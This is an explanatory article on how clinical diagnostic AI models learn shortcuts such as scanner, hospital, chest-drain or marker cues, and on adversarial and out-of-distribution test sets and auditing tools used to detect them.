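# Adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets for finding shortcuts in clinical diagnostic AI

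## Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set misses them

Diagnostic AI models are programs that take medical data (a radiograph, a tissue slide, a written case) and return a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Most models that interpret images are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the network examples with known diagnoses and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs match those diagnoses. This procedure doesn't require the network to rely on the signs a doctor would use. Any feature that helps separate sick patients from healthy ones in the training examples will lower the error, including the make of the scanner or a tube inserted after the diagnosis.

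A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a diagnosis that holds in the collected data but is not evidence of the disease and may not hold in other data. It becomes a shortcut when a model learns to rely on it. An adversarial test set contains cases chosen, edited or rewritten so that a model relying on a shortcut fails, while the right answer stays clear to an expert.

### Training, testing and the random split

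Developers hold some cases back from training to check whether it has worked. They usually divide one dataset at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final score. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, for example, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) divided chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection into parts of 80%, 10% and 10%, keeping all of a patient's images in the same part.

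Because the split is random, the test set is in-distribution, meaning that its cases come from the same sources as the training data and were gathered in the same way. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how the model will do on more cases of the same kind. But the split also reproduces the dataset's regularities in each part, including the spurious ones. If one scanner produced 90% of the images of diseased lungs, it produced about 90% of them in the test set too, so recognising the scanner improves the model's test score just as it improved its performance in training. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) gives this as one reason shortcuts go unnoticed.

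In some fields, few developers validate their models on external data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8% of the studies it covered had done so.

### How the scores work

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Accuracy is the share of all patients it gets right. Accuracy depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients in the test set who have the disease, and *Mind your prevalence!* gives the relation:

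accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

At a prevalence of 5%, a model that classifies every patient as healthy has 95% accuracy but zero sensitivity. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50%.

Many models return a graded score, and the user picks the threshold above which it counts as a positive. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, warn against relying on any single metric. That is sound advice, but using more metrics may not help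 at all in detecting a shortcut.

### An invented example

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *ShortKit-ML* notes that researchers have found real models relying on drains. As a hypothetical example, suppose a test set holds 1,000 radiographs, half of them with pneumothorax, and the model responds only to drains.

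| Patients | Radiographs | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 450 | Pneumothorax | 450 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | No pneumothorax | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 10 | Pneumothorax | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 490 | No pneumothorax | 490 |

The model's results would look respectable in a paper. It gets 940 of 1,000 right, an accuracy of 94%, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a balanced accuracy of 94%. Across all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, it ranks 88.2% correctly and ties on another 11.6%, which gives an AUC of 0.94.

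Yet the model misses all 50 undrained pneumothoraces and wrongly diagnoses pneumothorax in all 10 patients who have a drain but not the condition. The patients with an undrained pneumothorax are the ones who need the diagnosis, since clinicians have already found and treated the others. If each of the four rows had 250 cases, the same model would get 500 right and 500 wrong, no better than chance. Each row is a test group, a set of cases that share a diagnosis and a suspect feature. The model's failures in two groups barely lowered the overall score because those groups made up only 6% of the data.

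Real data can show a similar pattern. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier using only properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. The classifier distinguished tumour from tumour-free images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour scans. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 0.967 when given the scans themselves. The collection's compilers had merged several sources, and the tumour-free images came from a different source than the tumour images.

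Their comparison dataset, children's chest X-rays, shows even more directly how much the result depends on the split. When Vangala and colleagues repeatedly trained the file-property classifier on four fifths of the training images and tested it on the remaining fifth, it scored 0.992. On the dataset's separate official test set it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. A developer who had tested only within the training images would have missed this drop. The networks in this study received only pixels, not file properties, so the experiment measures how well an image's origin predicts its label, not whether a given network exploits that origin.

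### Memorised cases and overused benchmarks

Unlike a shortcut, ordinary overfitting shows up on a random test split, because the model has memorised accidental details of its training cases and does badly on new ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model might learn by the data they work on. An overfitting rule works on the training data but fails on a random test set. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from them. The intended rule works on all of these. In the paper's example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position was no longer linked to shape.

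A random split reveals memorisation only if the test cases are new. Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a model that screens photographs of the retina for 15 conditions, described in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*. Its mean AUC was 0.976 when they split the data by image. They then used the pattern of blood vessels to infer which photographs came from the same patient and kept each patient on one side of the split, and the mean AUC fell to 0.934. The inference is imperfect, so some patients may still have photographs on both sides.

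Keeping each patient's images out of either the training set or the test set is good practice, but neither that nor removing duplicates eliminates shortcuts such as a scanner or a drain, which different patients share. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the test images in the main brain-tumour collection had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing those images raised the average balanced accuracy of nine networks by only 0.009 and left the link between source and diagnosis unchanged.

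Repeated use of a public benchmark causes a further kind of overfitting. Teams keep the changes that raise their score on the same public cases, and over many rounds their choices come to fit the quirks of those cases. Drawing the cases at random doesn't prevent this, because the overfitting happens after they are drawn. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, measured the effect in one competition entry, where the public leaderboard used 103 frames and the private one used 206. Only 9 of 20 late corrections moved the private score in the same direction as the public score. *Machine learning for medical imaging* reports that, across eight medical-imaging competitions, the noise between public and private scores is often larger than the improvements teams compete over.

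It is doubtful how far this carries over to large benchmarks, which are far bigger than Kooklan's public split. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard photograph collections, models did 11–14% worse on the new ImageNet set and 3–15% worse on the new CIFAR-10 set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes those drops mainly to differences between the old and new images, with overfitting to the benchmark a minor factor.

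The exam questions may also have been in a language model's training text. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models only the answer choices of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models could reconstruct about one in four, but their accuracy held up on the rest. Withholding the answer choices lowered accuracy far more, from a mean of 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop must come from recall being harder than recognition, so it does not by itself prove a shortcut.

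### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The cases in an adversarial test set can be ordinary radiographs, such as one showing a pneumothorax without a drain, and can be selected without access to the model. They differ from adversarial examples in computer vision, which are usually ordinary images with a tiny, often invisible change that an attacker computes to flip a model's answer. *MedEinst* (2026) applies adversarial testing to text, using altered diagnostic cases intended to catch language models that follow statistical patterns when the evidence supports a different diagnosis.

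The two senses are still related. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to nonrobust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse and people cannot make sense of. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) asked whether medical images contain them too.

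Researchers trained a network on each of five small-image datasets from the MedMNIST collection. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a wrong diagnosis at random and changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range so that the network gave that diagnosis. They then relabelled the altered images with the wrong diagnoses. To a specialist, the images look unchanged and mislabelled, and only their nonrobust features still match the labels. New networks trained on these images scored well above chance on normal, correctly labelled images from all five datasets, even though the wrong labels should have made them useless. Balanced accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

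Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to withstand such pixel changes, which pushes them towards robust features. These networks did worse than standard ones on normal test images, scoring 76.08% against 88.55% on the tissue slides. They did better on images degraded by blur, noise or altered contrast, scoring 45.78% against 24.89%. The gain was larger for retinal scans, from 27.72% to 60.90%. The exception was pneumonia X-rays, where the network trained on nonrobust features alone also did well on degraded images. The study used 32 by 32 pixel images, one type of network and artificial degradation, so it doesn't show how the networks would perform on images from another hospital.

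A nonrobust feature thus behaves much like a shortcut, since it raises accuracy on in-distribution data and the gain tends to disappear when conditions change. But a pixel attack is a poor substitute for a shortcut test. A chest drain is large and visible, and a network that resists invisible changes may still depend on it completely. A successful attack may also reveal nothing about the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used everyday photographs and house numbers to separate attacks that exploit predictive features from attacks that exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network. Blind-spot attacks mostly fail on otherwise identical networks trained from a different random start.

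### Equal scores, different failures

Training data often don't determine whether a model learns a shortcut like the one in the drain example. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and the models can fail in different ways on data from other sources.

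D'Amour and colleagues showed this with ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007), although the new camera supplied only 287 test cases. Two of the versions were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in calibration on the new one. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker results. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and they call that finding exploratory.

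A test result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the training procedure, so a developer who retrains a model has to test it again. Comparisons between models are also less reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) questions how much a significant difference between two medical-imaging models means if two training runs of the same model can differ significantly.

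D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which change the test conditions and measure how a model's answers change. Testers can compare results across patient subgroups, use data from a different instrument, or alter individual cases to see whether the output changes when it should not.

### Unfamiliar data and invented findings

Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use data that differ from the training data in hospital, scanner, population or type of input. They can expose a shortcut that nobody thought to look for, because a correlation peculiar to one hospital is unlikely to hold at another. But they don't show whether a lower score comes from a shortcut, poorer images or sicker patients. They also miss correlations that hold at both hospitals, as the one with drains may well do.

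Models that answer in prose also need tests for hallucination, which means presenting as fact something that neither the input nor medical knowledge supports. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists wrong drug doses, made-up diseases and citations to nonexistent research as examples. Pathak and colleagues link some hallucinations to shortcuts, because a model that imitates a prompt's format and common word patterns may invent answers when those patterns change. Hallucination tests check the statements around the diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself, so they can catch a correct answer based on a finding that isn't in the image.

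## Shortcuts found in diagnostic models

Researchers have studied misleading signals from hospitals and their scanners, treatment the patient has already received, marks and positioning in the image, and the patient's sex, age or race. A second disease that often accompanies the one being diagnosed can also mislead a model, as can the wording of a question put to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

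Encoding a signal is easy to confuse with relying on it. A signal is encoded if a classifier can learn to detect it from the image or from the numbers a network computes from the image. A network relies on the signal if its diagnosis changes when the signal changes but the disease doesn't. For example, a network can encode the make of the scanner without using it in the diagnosis. Researchers can prove encoding by training one more classifier, but to prove reliance they have to break or reverse the link between the signal and the disease and check whether the diagnoses change.

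### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth Health chose a deliberately absurd task for *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024). They trained ResNet18 networks, a small standard type of image classifier, to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) quotes the paper as reporting an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. ZME Science wrongly reported these figures as accuracy rates.

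Neither figure is high enough for clinical use, but both are well above chance. Since no one thinks eating beans leaves a trace in the knee, the most likely explanation is that diet correlates with things an X-ray does show. Medical Independent gives differences in X-ray equipment as one example, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year the X-ray was taken. Anatomy may also contribute. If men drink more beer and have larger knees, a network can predict beer drinking to some extent by estimating the patient's sex. The study doesn't establish which of these cues the networks used.

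An AUC above chance is not evidence that the label is visible in the anatomy. The mistake is obvious when the label is beer drinking, but the same AUC would look like a discovery if the label were early arthritis or future fracture.

### Hospitals and scanners

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

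Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH were so far apart that the hospital itself was a good predictor of pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on pooled test images from the two hospitals. A network trained on images from both reached 0.931 on the same pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

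A network can have a higher AUC on the combined data than on either hospital's data alone because the AUC measures how often it ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. At these rates, roughly three quarters of such pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

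A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technologists place on patients to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but removing them would have done little to hide which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

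The results so far concern what a network encodes. To test what it relies on, the researchers built five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. The overall pneumonia rate stayed at 5%, and men and women had the same rate. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

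| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on test data from the hospitals they were trained on. The extra AUC must come from the hospital differences, since nothing else about the cohorts changed. The evidence that this harmed performance at other hospitals is weaker. Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the most imbalanced Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819).

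Images from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency room, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency room's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the pneumonia network could have used the department as a shortcut, but the researchers did not test whether it did.

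In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) traced a network's fracture predictions to facts about the patient and the process of care.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. This was close to the worst case for shortcut learning, because any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from an online collection, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset that they expected to be cleaner, with positives and negatives from the same region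 of Spain.

Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, a loss of about half the networks' advantage over chance. Training on the regional dataset did not prevent this loss. Its negatives came from a single hospital and its positives from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

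DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the drop occurred only because the new test was harder. Images chosen for publication probably show more obvious disease than those of an average patient with a positive swab, so the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and it also remained with simpler networks. Spurious correlations are therefore the best explanation, though these results don't identify which ones.

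Diagnostic models may use image contrast and sharpness as shortcuts. Both vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software, and a developer can't crop them out like a marker, because disease also appears as differences in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a way to test a dataset for these shortcuts. They randomly split 46,894 chest X-rays without abnormal findings into two halves, changed the contrast of one half and trained networks to tell the halves apart. They did the same for sharpness. Because the split was random and neither half contained disease, the altered contrast or sharpness was the only systematic difference the networks could learn.

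The team then checked these detectors on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The detectors performed close to chance on these X-rays, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. After the researchers planted a contrast or sharpness difference between the two groups, the detectors separated them perfectly. On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, the sharpness detector had an AUC of 0.84 for separating positives from negatives, and the contrast detector had 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

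Zhang and colleagues also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. On test images from their own datasets, the COVIDx model had an AUC of 1.00 and the Henry Ford model had 0.78, so those scores alone favored the COVIDx model. On the three outside collections, the COVIDx model scored between 0.57 and 0.61, while the Henry Ford model scored between 0.75 and 0.79. This is good evidence that COVIDx contains shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the model used contrast or sharpness in particular, because COVIDx positives and negatives may also differ in other ways.

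### Same fingerprint, harmless or harmful

The clearest separation between what a diagnostic model encodes and what it relies on comes from photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) used calf images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two scanners of the same model.

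The researchers first tried to remove the differences between the machines by filling in the signals of broken sensors, filtering out ring-shaped noise and aligning the images by depth. Much of the visible difference disappeared, but a network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. On only a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with all the laser's wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

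They then varied how strongly the choice of machine was correlated with disease in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. For example, if half the people are ill and each machine images half of everyone, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means that one machine imaged 75% of the ill people and 25% of the healthy ones.

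A network trained on data with a correlation of φ = −0.5 between machine and diagnosis did well on test sets where that correlation was the same or stronger. Its AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test set weakened and then reversed. The network tended to classify people examined on the first machine as ill and those examined on the second as healthy. A network trained at φ = 0 gave stable results on every test set and showed no clear difference between machines.

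Both networks saw images with the same fingerprints, so the fingerprints alone did not lower performance. Bender and colleagues describe this with two terms from earlier work, detectability (whether a model can pick up the signal) and utility (whether the signal helps to predict the label in the training data). A signal must have both to become a shortcut. The network trained on balanced data also serves as a control model because it is known to lack the shortcut. Its score held steady, so harder test images can't explain the other network's decline.

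Some bias was already measurable at a φ of 0.25. In the simplified case above, that is a split of 62.5% to 37.5%, which uneven recruitment could easily produce in a small study. At a perfect correlation, the networks classified people entirely by which machine was used. The threshold may be higher in other tasks, because here the machine was very easy to recognise and the disease was hard to detect (an AUC of about 0.77). The two machines were also different versions of the same model, and only one had European certification, so two identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

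After balanced training, the network's early layers still encoded the machine's identity, and only the deeper layers gave more weight to disease. Checking the early layers alone would have flagged a model whose diagnoses were sound. The remaining machine information could still cause errors if someone reused those layers for another task.

### Treatment that gives the answer away

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a real case similar to the previous section's invented chest drain example. In the collection it examined, most X-rays labelled as pneumothorax contain a chest drain. The model performed far worse on pneumothorax cases without a drain than its overall result suggested.

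This comparison is strong evidence that the model is unsafe to use on untreated patients, but weaker evidence that the drain is the reason. Undrained pneumothoraces may also be smaller and harder to see, and the paper lists subtle visual features as a separate cause of such gaps. To isolate the drain's effect, a tester would have to add or remove the drain without changing the lung.

The labels may encourage models to use chest drains as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumothorax. The labels in ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection, come from radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes earlier findings that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. If the drain has already removed the air, it may be the only thing left in the image that matches the label. A model that correctly reports no pneumothorax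 is then marked wrong. The paper therefore repeated its main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model that relies on signs of treatment can still perform well at other hospitals. They gave the hypothetical example of a model that had learned to detect chest drains, which are used to treat a collapsed lung. In an emergency department, it would miss patients who had not yet been treated. They also worried that a model could link pneumonia with images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. Such a model might generalise well but be of little clinical use.

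Some gaps between groups of cases matter little to patients. *Hidden Stratification* also reports a gap involving degenerative disease in a collection of bone X-rays. The paper describes the likely harm as small, since degenerative disease seldom surprises doctors and is unlikely to cause sudden complications.

### Marks and positioning

DeGrave and colleagues ran an experiment that isolated a single feature. They began with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the COVID-19 images and the rest. Highlighting alone does not prove that the network relies on a feature, so the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays and ran the network again.

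They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In the uninfected patient's image, the new marker raised the log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, or the probability from about one in a million to one half. In the infected patient's image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. This is also a large change, but the probability was still nearly 99%, so the marker can't have been the network's only cue.

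Because pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, the researchers also swapped 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size as a control. They calculated a p-value as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that changed the output more than the marker did. The p-value was 0.001 for the infected patient, meaning that no random swap had a larger effect than the marker, and 0.005 for the uninfected patient, meaning that four did.

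The position of the patient's shoulders in the image also affected the network's predictions. Shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of the image in patients with COVID-19 and slightly lower in other patients. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5. The predicted probability rose from roughly 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%, so the network still classified the image correctly. Accuracy would not have changed, which is a good reason to look at the model's raw output in such tests.

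A doctor may place a ruler beside a skin lesion that looks worrying, or outline it in surgical ink before removing it. A model trained on photographs of these lesions can then use either mark as a sign of the doctor's suspicion. Pathak and colleagues cite work in which networks that predict skin cancer relied on rulers or skin tone instead of the lesion's form. A before-and-after comparison is a good test for reliance on rulers or ink, since researchers can photograph the same lesion with and without them.

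Shortcuts that lie outside the relevant anatomy are comparatively easy to investigate, because a tester can hide that anatomy and see whether the model still performs well. *Mask of Truth* applied this test to several kinds of image. For chest X-rays, the AUCs on masked images gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. For retinal photographs, in which the networks had to detect the eye disease glaucoma, the AUCs gave no sign of a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* does not conclude that these networks are free of shortcuts, because a network may look at the correct region but use the wrong feature within it, which neither masking nor a saliency map will expose.

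### Sex, age and race

It is harder to tell whether a patient attribute is a shortcut than whether a ruler or a scanner is. Age and sex affect the risk of many diseases, so their link to a diagnosis may not be an artifact of data collection. But a doctor who requests an X-ray reading already knows the patient's age. If the model's answer depends partly on its own estimate of that age, the doctor may count age twice.

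Patient attributes such as sex tend to remain detectable in images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both the training and external hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut at both, and its performance would not drop on the external test. Some of the diagnostic networks' external performance (AUC of 0.70 or 0.76) may therefore also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

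A shortcut can make a diagnostic model perform differently for men and women. Earlier studies had found that models detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether chest drains could explain this gap, since the proportion of patients with a drain differed between men and women. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the gap was significant when drains had their natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). They repeated the sampling of training and test data ten times. The paper reasonably concludes that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. Some of the gap may remain after balancing, because a difference can exist without reaching statistical significance.

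Case mix can create a false gap between groups in the same way. If one group's test images contain more of the findings a model handles badly, the model will look biased against that group even if it treats identical cases the same. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* controls for this by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for each demographic group. Other group comparisons should do the same, or at least report how the case mix differs.

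### Records and sensors

Models that don't use images can also learn shortcuts. In a review, Pathak and colleagues describe models of clinical time series, such as bedside monitor readings, that treated timestamps and the brand of the monitor as important features. They also list vital-sign models whose predictions varied with the patient's location or the time of day. Location and timing can predict how sick a patient is because hospitals put their sickest patients in particular rooms and measure them more often. The review only briefly summarizes other people's work, however, and doesn't give figures showing how much the predictions depended on these cues.

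Small studies of wearable or optical sensors carry a similar risk. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* graded 37 studies that estimate blood sugar without drawing blood. It rated a study as high risk if the model received a variable such as age or body mass index directly, since the model might then predict from the person's profile rather than the optical signal. It also rated a study as high risk if it reported near-perfect accuracy in fewer than ten people without a confirmed test on new participants. These grades are based on how the studies were designed, so they identify where a shortcut is possible but don't show that a model used one.

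### Newer models

There is little evidence so far that newer network designs are less easily misled than DenseNet-121, the 2017 design used in Zech's and DeGrave's main experiments. Bender and colleagues worked mainly with EfficientNetV2 and found the same pattern when they repeated their experiments with a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. In their experiments, the makeup of the training data determined whether a shortcut formed. Zhang and colleagues trained their contrast and sharpness detectors with five designs, the latest from 2022, and all five learned the planted difference perfectly.

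Many developers now start from a large encoder, a network that has already learned from a great many images and turns each new one into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ShortKit-ML* examined such encoders in April 2026, including RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, both built for medical images. It looked for traces of sex, age and race in embeddings of chest X-rays from two public collections. The condition it tests for is

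I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the embedding, A the attribute, Y the diagnosis and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In words, the embedding says something about the patient's sex even among patients with the same diagnosis.

Thirteen detection methods each gave a yes-or-no result for every case. Three of them also flagged artificial data that contained no signal, so only the other ten are informative. Of those ten, three to five detected sex in CheXpert, depending on the encoder, and two or three detected it in MIMIC-CXR. Three or four detected age and race in CheXpert, and two did in MIMIC-CXR. For each encoder, exactly the same methods flagged age and race, which the paper attributes to its yes-or-no thresholds rather than to any similarity between the two.

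Recent medical encoders therefore still contain these traces, though they are less clear than the raw vote of up to eight in thirteen suggests. But the formula doesn't include predictions, so it would give the same result for a diagnostic model that uses the patient's sex and for one that ignores it. Distinguishing between the two requires an experiment like Bender's, which varies the strength of the link between attribute and disease.

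## Finding suspect features and grouping real patients to test them

Bender and colleagues tested for a shortcut by varying the link between a feature and a disease. Testers who use this method must first have a feature they suspect. Researchers have often found one by luck, as Zech and colleagues did with the emergency room's reversed images.

A systematic search has five steps. The tester lists everything on record about the patient, the device and the imaging protocol, measures how strongly each item correlates with the diagnosis, and checks whether a network can predict the item from the image. The tester then ranks the suspect features and assembles groups of real patients in which the usual correlation between the feature and the diagnosis does not hold.

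### Listing and ranking the suspects

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, built a tool called G-AUDIT that automates the middle steps. It scores each recorded item for utility and detectability, the two properties a signal needs to become a shortcut. The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that the work had appeared in npj Digital Medicine.

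Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the diagnosis Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before the attribute is known, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the invented drain example, half the patients have a pneumothorax, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a drain leaves 0.31 bits, so the drain's utility is 0.69. If the four rows of that table had 250 cases each, the utility would be zero. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories, so its scores can't be read directly as bits.

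G-AUDIT can calculate utility from a spreadsheet alone, but it has to train networks to measure detectability. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the image, and applies that network to the part left out. It repeats this until every image has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

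In most diagnostic tasks, the disease itself changes the image, so a network could guess that a patient has a drain just by recognising the collapsed lung. G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate networks for patients with and without the disease. In some tasks, the label instead follows from the data, and separating patients by label can create a misleading correlation. Drenkow and colleagues give the example that, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the population. G-AUDIT therefore doesn't separate patients by label in such tasks.

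The audit of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, examined which attributes could help a model tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
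| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three features have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues had already cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks couldn't measure the original height directly. They suggest that height and width are proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about malignancy in this collection, so using it would not have helped a model there.

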